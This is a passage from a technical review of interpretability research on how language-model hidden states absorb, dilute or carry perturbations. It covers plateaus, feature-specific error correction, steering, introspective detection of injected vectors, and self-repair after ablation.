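Plateaus, where later states barely react to a perturbation, are compatible with the finding by Jaca and colleagues that very small perturbations produce nearly proportional responses. A response can be both small and proportional. In the toy calculation, eight layers reduce a displacement of 0.01 to about 0.00004 and one of 0.02 to about 0.00009, so doubling the initial displacement roughly doubles the final one.

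GPT-2 small behaves this way. Giglemiani and colleagues identify the plateau with the linear part at the start of the curve, before what they call the "blowup". Daniel Lee (2024) likewise reports from related experiments that, for short perturbations, the distance at the last layer grows linearly with their length. The straight lines that Janiak and colleagues found for similar prompts are also consistent with this reading, since a path that stays inside one region never reaches the nonlinear part.

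A plateau is flat relative to the jump that follows, which does not by itself establish absorption. Suppose that two states 40 units apart at an early layer lead to final states 200 units apart, and that moving the first 10 units along the path between the early states moves the final state by 10. A quarter of the way along the path, the curve has reached only 5% of its full height and looks flat, yet the later layers have removed none of the perturbation. To establish absorption, an experimenter has to compare the actual distances at the early and final layers.

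KL divergence can exaggerate the flatness further, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change. If a model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, a shift to 89% and 11% produces a divergence of about 0.0005. A shift ten times as large, to 80% and 20%, produces 0.037, which is about seventy times as much. A KL curve therefore starts out flat even when nothing in the model corrects the perturbation. Giglemiani and colleagues used L2 distance for their main results because KL plots obscured the structure of the plateaus.

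### Crossing from one region into another

Finlayson and colleagues examined the space between natural states in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated a state around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the output several layers later moved per unit of rotation. On circles through two natural states, this speed was low near each state and peaked between them, a peak they call a velocity barrier.

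Artificial states lacked the barrier. One kind came from a normal distribution with the natural mean and covariance, and the other from shuffling each coordinate among natural states. Two artificial states usually shared a single low-speed region. The height of the barrier was enough to tell natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of artificial state. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one.)

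In GPT-2 small, predictions changed as soon as an artificial state was perturbed, but in these newer models artificial states, like natural ones, were in a low-speed region. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different models, numbers of layers and measures. But a flat neighbourhood alone is a less reliable sign of a natural state than the GPT-2 experiment suggested, and the barriers between natural states seem more distinctive.

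Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions "attracting basins". They mainly compare speeds with one another, so differences in a low-speed region grow less than they do nearby but do not necessarily shrink.

The barriers also matter for steering, which means adding a vector to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. When the experimenters moved states in Llama along a direction from English to Chinese, the predicted token switched from English to Chinese script as the state passed from one low-speed region to the next. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they steered the state of only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a region associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states of later tokens were also in that region. This resembles reorganisation, but the model processed the later tokens with the refusal's opening words in context, so their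 states don't show that the effect of the steering persisted internally.

They then used the regions to choose the steering strength. For each token, their method set the strength so that the state landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, this produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength, and cut non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence than the maps alone that the regions affect behaviour, because the method uses the regions to predict which strength will work.

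### Why feature directions should be different

The size of a plateau depends on the direction of the perturbation, and one theory of how networks compute predicts which directions will be sensitive. It starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, each active feature interferes slightly with reading the others.

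Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that also compute with features stored this way. They treat a feature f_k as an on-or-off property, and call it linearly represented with interference ε if some vector r_k reads it off the hidden state a(x) to within that error for every input x:

| r_k · a(x) − f_k(x) | < ε

Their basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. Another solution uses fewer neurons by connecting each one to a random subset of features, so that it activates when at least two of them are on. The network then estimates the AND of two features by averaging the activations of the neurons connected to both. This works because only a few features are on at any time, so the neurons rarely respond to the wrong pair. Each estimate still has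 a small error.

The errors can build up when one layer computes with the output of another, so Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with correction layers. With these, a network of width d can emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, at any depth that is polynomial in the width. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the result covers all but a negligible share of inputs and requires that few features be active at any point in the circuit. Hänni and colleagues prove that correction layers are sufficient. It is reasonable to infer from how errors accumulate that a trained language model needs something similar, but this is harder to prove.

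A correction layer has to remove interference without removing features. A threshold can do this because interference is spread thinly across many features. Suppose the state has 4,096 dimensions and an active feature has a reading of 10. A random perturbation of length 10 changes a given feature's reading by about 10/√4096 = 0.16, and even the most affected of 100,000 features changes by about 0.7. If the layer sets every reading below 5 to zero, it removes the whole perturbation. A perturbation of length 10 along a single feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 10, so it passes the threshold.

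The same threshold makes mixtures of features less effective than pure features. A perturbation along one feature's direction crosses the threshold at length 5. If it is split evenly between two perpendicular features, its component along each is only 0.71 times its length, so it needs a length of about 7.1 to cross. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selectivity feature-specific error correction, and they test for it by comparing pure directions with mixtures.

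### The shape of a plateau's edge

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B and the layer-2 rotation described earlier. For each direction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the median response over 30 anchors, the last-token states of 30 five-token web snippets. They recorded the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation at which this median passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it because sensitivities varied by a factor of up to about 70 (measured by KL divergence).

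For two directions made perpendicular to each other and to the original state, they rotated towards mixtures

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

with φ running from 0° (pure d₁) to 90° (pure d₂). If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and α(φ) is that of the mixture, their model predicts

( sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁ )^p + ( sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂ )^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ adjusts for the sensitivity of each direction, so p measures only how mixtures compare with pure directions. At p = 2, the boundary is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. Above 2, the boundary bulges towards a square, and mixtures need a larger dose.

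For two equally sensitive directions, α₁ = α₂. In an even mixture φ is 45°, and both cos φ and sin φ equal 1/√2. The equation becomes

2 · ( sin α / (√2 · sin α₁) )^p = 1, so sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The ratio is 1 at p = 2 and about 1.06 at p = 2.4, the value the experimenters found for their wealth and gender directions. At p = 2.4, if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 40°, the even mixture breaks it at about 43°. With completely separate thresholds, as in the example with readings of 5, p is infinite and the ratio is 1.41.

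They fitted p for hundreds of pairs. The contrastive directions come from matched prompts and cover 14 concepts such as tense and sentiment, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The MELBO directions were chosen by searching for those that change later layers the most. The third set of candidates comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Among the controls, the PCA directions are those along which natural states vary most, and the random-difference directions are averages of the differences between unrelated prompts.

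| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

Random differences are the most informative baseline, because they are built the same way as the contrastive directions except that the prompts share no concept. The contrastive and autoencoder results are clearly above this baseline. The MELBO interval overlaps with it, so the evidence for MELBO is weaker.

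The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5 families. Mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all models and changes to the set-up, including later perturbation layers and other measures of the response. When the experimenters gradually turned 40 of the contrastive pairs towards random directions, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

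The plateau itself doesn't determine p. The model behind the superellipse is

R(v) = F( Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p )

where R is the response to a perturbation v, the f_i are the privileged directions, the w_i are their sensitivities, and F can be almost any increasing function. F accounts for the flat start and the jump, and p describes only how sensitivity varies with direction. A model could have pronounced plateaus with p = 2.

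In a linear response, the squared size of the change is ‖Jv‖², a quadratic form, which corresponds to p = 2, so the Jacobian J can't explain an exponent above 2 in this model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim show that a quadratic form has too few degrees of freedom to make every feature direction more sensitive than all the directions between them, especially when there are more features than dimensions. The preference for feature directions must therefore come from the nonlinear response to larger perturbations.

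The boundary for a quadratic form is an ellipse, which tilts if the two perturbations push the later state in partly the same or partly opposite directions. Over the quarter turn that the experiment covers, a tilted ellipse can look like a superellipse with p above or below 2. These tilts should largely cancel across many pairs, and the controls do average close to 2, but sweeping the mixtures through a full circle would rule out tilt as an explanation more directly.

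To check the method where the true features are known, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to a two-layer network that removes noise from its input and has 1,024 neurons and between 4 and 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the directions until their cosine similarity with the true ones was about 0.8, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6. Language models could therefore be much more selective along their true features than the measured exponents suggest, if the candidate directions only approximate those features.

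That reading is plausible, but the toy network can't confirm it, because its neurons apply tanh³, which is very flat near zero and so suppresses small inputs by design. The check does show that the method detects selective correction where it exists, though the experimenters put little weight on the particular values.

The measured effect in language models is small and doesn't hold for every input. At some angles, a pure wealth or gender direction produced a larger response than the random baseline in as few as 63% of the anchors. A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches for directions that maximise p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

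### The puzzle of sparse-autoencoder errors

Experiments with sparse autoencoders had already suggested that models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. An autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state imperfectly, so the result lies some distance from the original. Wes Gurnee (2024) put these reconstructions back into GPT-2 small and compared them with random states at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the errors pathological, because an autoencoder that captured the model's real features should have missed only unimportant detail.

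Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, attributed much of the gap to Gurnee's choice of random directions as the baseline. Those directions were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point any way. Natural states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so isotropic noise falls largely in directions where they barely vary. The improved baseline draws two artificial states from a distribution with the natural mean and covariance and uses the difference between them as the direction. At layer 6, perturbations along these directions changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did. At other layers, the errors sometimes had more effect than the baseline and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

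The improved baseline also weakened Heimersheim and Mendel's evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive along feature directions. They had found that the model responds sooner to a perturbation towards another natural state than to one towards an artificial state. But both perturbations used the difference between the target and the original state, so they partly deleted the original. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between two other states, natural and artificial directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the GPT-2 report expressing less confidence in its result on directions. Partial deletion is less of a problem when comparing rotations, because every rotation by the same angle removes the same share of the original state's direction.

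Individual autoencoder directions all changed GPT-2's predictions more than isotropic noise did, but whether they exceeded the improved baseline depended on the autoencoder. Autoencoders that use fewer directions per state had more influential directions. Lee and Heimersheim also found that directions from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions had no stronger effect than those from ordinary autoencoders, although the former might be expected to matter most. These comparisons average the response to single directions at a given dose, while the later superellipse test compares pure directions with mixtures, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

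Even the improved baseline matches reconstruction errors imperfectly, because the errors depend systematically on the original state. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of that state predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. A reconstruction error can therefore have a different effect from a random perturbation with realistic statistics.

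### Plateaus without superposition

One objection to the error-correction account is that a well-trained model should have plateaus whether or not it uses superposition. Many slightly different texts should lead to the same prediction, so a model that performs well has to give similar outputs for the similar states they produce. Training does not require this for states that text never produces. Superposition would not be needed to explain the sensitive directions either. If the model reads information along particular directions, a perturbation along one of them changes that reading a lot, while a random perturbation hardly changes any one reading.

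In reply to this objection, Heimersheim agreed that the GPT-2 results can't distinguish superposition from its absence. He argued that correct behaviour explains why a model should be insensitive to small changes, but not how it achieves this. He also reported that the difference between natural and random directions disappeared when he moved the perturbation from the second layer to the twelfth. The difference had therefore come from the layers in between, not from the conversion of states into probabilities. Some form of correction must take place in those layers, though any mechanism with thresholds might provide it.

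The superellipse result is harder to explain by good performance alone because it concerns particular directions and their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect a general learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns displaced states to a lower-dimensional surface where natural states lie, but they argue that even then the network treats the candidate directions preferentially. This seems right, but it doesn't establish superposition. A network with fewer features than dimensions, each feature with its own threshold, would also have p above 2. The experiment tested 33 contrastive directions, far fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the six models, so it can't show that there are more privileged directions than dimensions.

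Experiments with assembled states are also hard to explain with the simplest superposition account. On that account, a natural state sits on a plateau because perhaps a hundred of its features are on and many thousands are off, so a random perturbation spreads thinly over the inactive ones. A state assembled from the same number of features should then have a plateau too. Giglemiani and colleagues built such states in GPT-2 small by replacing each active autoencoder direction with another that is active about equally often. These states had weaker plateaus than natural ones. The plateaus became more pronounced when the replacements also matched the angles between the original directions and the strongest one, but they were still weaker than those around natural states.

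The autoencoder's reconstruction errors accounted for little of the shortfall. The simple account may still hold, because the autoencoder's dictionary may differ from the features the model uses. If the two do match, the size of a plateau depends on which features occur together as well as on how many are active, and a correction mechanism that treats each feature separately would not produce that dependence.

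## Whether a perturbed state returns as it passes through the layers

The plateau experiments mostly compared the perturbed and unperturbed runs at a single late layer. Researchers test whether a state returns to its normal course by injecting a perturbation once and comparing the two runs at every later layer. The result depends heavily on how they measure the gap between the runs, because the hidden state's norm usually grows from layer to layer.

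### Moving a state to a chosen point

Fernando and Guitchounts followed states through Llama 3.1 8B in their teleportation experiment. They recorded hidden states before every attention and MLP block for 1,000 text samples, then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these states vary most. They laid a grid over the plane that the two directions span, typically of 10 by 10 points, and converted each point back into a full hidden state:

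x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + μ

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates of the grid point, and μ is the average of all the recorded states. They replaced the model's own state at the input to one layer with x while the model processed "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They then plotted where the state went within the plane.

Hidden states perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards their unperturbed path. They were less spread out and had a lower mean squared error than states perturbed at layer 0, which often stayed far from the path. Perturbations at layer 31 gave the most erratic results. Fernando and Guitchounts take these results as a sign that the model has stable channels that correct errors.

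The paper's comparison between layers is weaker than it looks. Almost no computation follows layer 31, which the paper calls the penultimate layer, so little could correct the state after a perturbation there. Hidden states have much smaller norms at layer 0 than in the middle layers, so if the grid covers the same range at every layer, as the description suggests, a perturbation at layer 0 is far larger relative to the original state. The paper also gives no numbers for the errors, and its discussion places the strongest correction in the lower layers, although its results suggest it is strongest in the middle ones.

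A bigger limitation is that the plane leaves out 4,094 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. x takes the average value in all of these, so the substitution deletes most of the state's information about the particular text. A state could return to its normal path within the plane and still be far from it in the full space. The experiment is therefore evidence only that the state returns along two important directions.

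### When a longer state looks like recovery

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, kept the model's own state and added a vector to it. Their model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training to follow instructions. The vector was a contrastive direction for a concept, such as betrayal as opposed to loyalty. They planned to track three measures across the layers, with r for the undisturbed state, r′ for the perturbed one and v for the injected vector:

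cosine similarity = cos(r′, r)

norm ratio = ‖r′‖ / ‖r‖

projection = (r′ − r) · v / ‖v‖

The projection is the length of the difference between the runs along the injected direction. The paper reports that the cosine returned towards 1 over the following layers and that the projection decayed exponentially. It concludes that the network "actively attenuates perturbations", but gives no rate of decay and no results for the norm ratio.

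Growth in the state's length is enough to move the cosine back towards 1. A simple example shows how this growth affects all three measures. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10. The later layers then add the same vectors in both runs, until the unperturbed state has length 50 and is still at right angles to the perturbation.

| | State of length 10 | State of length 50 |
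|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.894 | 0.995 |
| Norm ratio | 1.118 | 1.005 |
| Projection onto the injected vector | 5 | 5 |
| Distance between the runs | 5 | 5 |

The cosine is 10/√(10² + 5²) in the first column and 50/√(50² + 5²) in the second. The norm ratio is misleading in the same way, and only the projection is unaffected by this artefact.

Growth of the state could raise the cosine a great deal in Hahami and colleagues' experiments. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a median state length of 2.464 after layer 2 of the same model. In related tests, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector of length 6 at that layer, about 2.4 times the median. If the vector was at right angles to the state, the cosine started at 0.38. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average state grew by a factor of 8.8 over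 five sampled layers of a Llama model, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. Growth by a factor of 8.8 would raise the cosine from 0.38 to 0.96 even if later layers left the injected vector unchanged, so the rising cosine is very weak evidence of recovery. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which compares ten models, measures recovery as an angle within one part of the state, and growth can shrink an angle in the same way.

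The falling projection is better evidence, because it shows that later layers changed the difference between the runs. But they may have rotated the difference rather than removed it, and early layers in Llama 3.1 8B do mostly rotate small perturbations. Suppose each layer turns the difference by 30° into a new direction without shortening it. The projection is then multiplied by cos 30° ≈ 0.866 at every layer. After ten layers it has decayed exponentially from 5 to 1.2, but the distance between the runs is still 5.

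The distance would settle the matter, and the missing norm ratio would have helped to supply it. If c is the cosine and ρ is the norm ratio, the distance as a share of the undisturbed state's length is

√(1 + ρ² − 2ρc)

For the two columns of the table, this gives 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying these by the lengths, 10 and 50, gives a distance of 5 both times, so a researcher with all three numbers would see that nothing had disappeared. The Llama results as published are compatible with real absorption, rotation, or a mixture of the two.

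### Dilution without return

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) did measure the distance. It is about model merging, in which developers fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes together. Zhu perturbed a merged version of Qwen2.5-1.5B once, at layer 8, 14 or 20 of 28, and compared perturbations of equal length in four directions. One direction was random, and the other three came from differences between the fine-tuned models.

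By the end of the stack, the distance between the runs was 1.1 to 3.1 times the length of the original perturbation, so the perturbation had not shrunk in any condition. The state itself had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. Dividing by this growth gives a very different impression:

| Layer of the perturbation | Share remaining relative to the state's length |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26–53% |
| 14 | 51–71% |
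| 20 | 79–102% |

A researcher who looked only at relative distance could have reported 74% recovery in the best case. Zhu calls this effect dilution and notes that the perturbed run never rejoined the undisturbed one.

Dilution weakens a perturbation's influence on later blocks because of normalisation, but dilution would happen even in a network with no tendency to correct errors.

Growth in the state can't explain the whole pattern. The random perturbation kept only about half as much of its relative size as the others did. For example, when Zhu injected the perturbations at layer 8, the random one kept 26% and the others kept 47% to 53%. The state grew by the same amount in each case, so the layers must have amplified the three task-related directions more. This fits the plateau experiments, where random directions usually had the weakest effects. The perturbations were small, at roughly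 1.5% to 14% of the state's length. This suggests that even a modest perturbation can persist internally instead of being absorbed.

Zhu's work also shows that one quantity can return while the state as a whole does not. When a merged model combines two sets of weight changes, its hidden state contains an interaction term, which is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Zhu subtracted this term at an early layer. By the later layers it had grown back to 99% of its normal length and pointed in almost the same direction as before (cosine 0.99). The later layers still contained both sets of weight changes and produced the term again. Zhu calls this regeneration and avoids the word "attractor" because the state as a whole stayed displaced. Experiments that track a projection or a few principal components need the same caution, since those quantities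 can return while the rest of the state does not.

### Asking the model about the perturbation

A perturbation that becomes small relative to the state may still leave a trace that the model can use. One way to test this is to perturb a hidden state and ask the model what happened.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Each injected vector represented one of 50 words. To compute the vector, Lindsey recorded the model's state after "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average state for other words. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept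 correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

The outcome also depended on the strength of the injection. The model usually didn't report weak injections. Strong ones caused breakdown, in which the model fixated on the concept or produced garbled text. At intermediate strengths, some answers denied the injection while showing its influence. After an injection of "ocean", the model reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The perturbation had clearly reached the output, but it hadn't produced a correct report.

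This experiment does not cleanly test whether a trace of the perturbation remains after the state recovers, because Lindsey injected the vector at every token of the response and only the last third of the layers came after the injection. The perturbation therefore had little chance to fade before the model answered.

Another, simpler explanation for any "yes" answer is that the injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1. In Llama, Hahami and colleagues found that injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" for questions like "Is the Earth flat?" as well as for the question about detection, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.999. A general shift towards "yes" completely explains Llama's apparent detection.

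They matched Lindsey's 20% rate for detecting and naming a concept in the best of many settings. This seems to amount to two successes, since there were ten concepts and the answers were deterministic. The rate across all settings was 3.3%.

### Locating the altered sentence

To get around the bias towards "yes", Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten numbered sentences and injected a vector only at the tokens of one of them. They supplied the start of the answer, up to the word "SENTENCE", and counted the highest-scoring number as Llama's choice. A general push towards "yes" can't select the correct number. Llama located the altered sentence with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strength, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

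Both abilities depended on early injections. They worked at about layers 0 to 5 and failed from about layer 15.

A simplified version with five sentences shows how the information reaches the answer. Hahami and colleagues made an injection at layer 2 and measured how much each head's attention to each sentence, from the last token of the prompt, changed. At layer 3, attention increased most to the altered sentence for all 32 heads in every trial. In layers 20 to 31, this happened only 37% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance.

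They also applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the last token's state at each layer to get an early answer. These answers were right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Attention thus responds to the perturbation almost immediately, but the last token's state takes many more layers to yield a correct answer. Even if the states of the altered sentence later return to normal, other tokens may already have received information about the change.

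Late injections may have failed in Hahami and colleagues' experiments because they were too small relative to the hidden state. The experiments used the same vector lengths at every layer, so an injection 2.4 times as long as the state at layer 2 would be only 0.28 times as long once the state had grown by a factor of 8.8. This explanation is more natural than recovery, which Hahami and colleagues think is partly responsible because it removes the perturbation before it can affect the answer. An early injection passes through more layers, so recovery should weaken it more than a late one.

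Dose may not be the only factor, however. Rubin and colleagues ran a nine-sentence version on OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers, and scaled each vector to the typical state length at the layer where they injected it. With a vector four times that length, the model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time after an injection at layer 0 but only 37.7% of the time after one at layer 6. The relative dose was the same, and more than fifty layers remained in both cases. It is unclear why the later injection works so much worse.

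### Telling two kinds of noise apart

A concept vector has a meaning, so it may lead the model to produce related words even if the model has no information about the change itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) instead tested perturbations with no meaning on eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They changed the output of every attention and MLP block at the tokens of one sentence, either by adding Gaussian noise or by applying dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest.

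Given two sentences, every model identified the perturbed one at least about 80% of the time once the perturbation was strong enough, and most reached 100%. Over a range of strengths, the models also answered simple questions about the sentences' content correctly at least 95% of the time. If the perturbation had only made them favour the perturbed sentence, they would have got about half of these questions wrong.

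Yes/no detection was also more reliable than in Hahami and colleagues' experiments. At the highest strengths in this range, most models reported a perturbation at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. When there was no perturbation, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. The same perturbations rarely made models answer "yes" to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so a general shift towards "yes" can't explain the result.

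Most of these experiments applied the perturbation again at every layer, so the hidden state had little chance to recover. But Fornasiere and colleagues also perturbed only the first third of the layers, and the models then located the sentence slightly better than when every layer was perturbed. A usable trace of the perturbation must therefore have survived the remaining two-thirds of the layers.

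Naming the kind of perturbation was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became steadily more accurate as both dropout and noise grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was so biased towards the answer "dropout" that it identified noise correctly only 4.4% of the time at the lowest strength and 14.5% at the highest. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it had almost no bias, and its accuracy on noise reached 86.7%. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern. This is reasonable evidence that the two models connect the perturbations with the right words, though nobody has explained how.

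### Information that the model does not report

A perturbation can also leave a clear trace in the hidden state that the model's answer does not reflect. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier separate from the model, to identify the altered sentence from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They compared the probe's answers with the model's at different stages of OLMo's training. In every comparison, they injected a vector four times the typical state length at layer 0 and read the state at layer 24.

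| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance accuracy is 11.1%. From the early checkpoint's answers alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the perturbation left no usable trace, yet the probe could identify its location almost perfectly. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The probe's success also doesn't establish that the trained model uses the same information when it answers correctly.

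Some of the trace exists before any training. With OLMo's initial weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled its training labels. In a separate test, they built three random networks, left out the question about altered sentences, and injected vectors eight times the typical state length. A probe could identify the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, against about 11% without an injection. When they stopped later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, the difference at those tokens vanished. Ordinary attention is therefore enough to spread such a trace, without a learned mechanism for self-monitoring.

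Locating a perturbation also seems much easier than detecting and naming one. The base version of OLMo could locate perturbations, whereas none of the base models Lindsey tested had more successes than false alarms on the concept task. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn against treating success at locating perturbations as evidence that a model can report on its computation more generally.

Most of these injections were large, but even a small difference downstream can carry information. Suppose two runs end up 0.5 apart in a state of length 50. The difference is 1% of the state's length, and if it is at right angles to the state, the cosine similarity between the two runs is 0.99995. By most of the measures above, the state has recovered. But if ordinary states vary by only about 0.05 along the direction of the difference, the difference is ten times the normal variation, and a later layer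 that reads that direction could distinguish the two runs almost every time.

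## What happens when a component is removed

Besides injecting vectors, researchers take away what an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer would have written, a technique called ablation. This too is a perturbation. If a component normally adds u to the residual stream and the researcher substitutes ũ, the stream is displaced by

δ = ũ − u

Researchers choose the direction and size of a vector they inject, but when they ablate a component, the direction and size of the perturbation depend on what that component would have written to the hidden state. Removing the same head can therefore be a large perturbation for one text and a negligible one for another.

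The size of the perturbation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, which removes only what is specific to the current text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 6 for the current text, 4 on average, and 1 for another text. All three methods could be described as removing the head, but they shift the residual stream along that direction by −6, −2 and −5 respectively.

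### Direct and total effects

A logit is the score a model gives a token before the softmax. The final state is the sum of everything the components wrote, so if the final normalisation factor stays fixed, each component contributes a share of a token's logit, called its direct effect. The total effect of removing the component is the change in the logit after all later layers have responded.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removal also deprives later layers of an input they use. Often it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the discrepancy as

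self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the removed component's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced by an output with none, ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this discrepancy in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, as reported in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they resample-ablated one layer's attention or MLP block at a time, using substitutes from 15 other prompts.

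Removing the attention block of layer 18 caused the attention block of layer 20 to raise the answer's logit more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, but they lowered it less when an attention block that promoted the token was removed. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the removed block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts, and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

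Wang and colleagues had earlier reported "backup" heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout might have produced them. Dropout removes random parts of a network's activations during training, which favours redundancy. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensates for removed components, so dropout can't be necessary.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads rather than whole attention blocks, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. When the same head was removed, the rest of the model made up for almost none of its effect on some tokens and overcompensated on others.

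Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the state by a factor S proportional to its length. A head that promotes the right answer usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the state and S falls to S′. Everything that remains then counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose a logit is 10, the removed head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the state shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss without any response from later heads or MLPs.

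Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because the fractions on some tokens were so extreme that they had to cap them between 0 and 100%. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the hidden state shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. This is one reason they advise against zero ablation.

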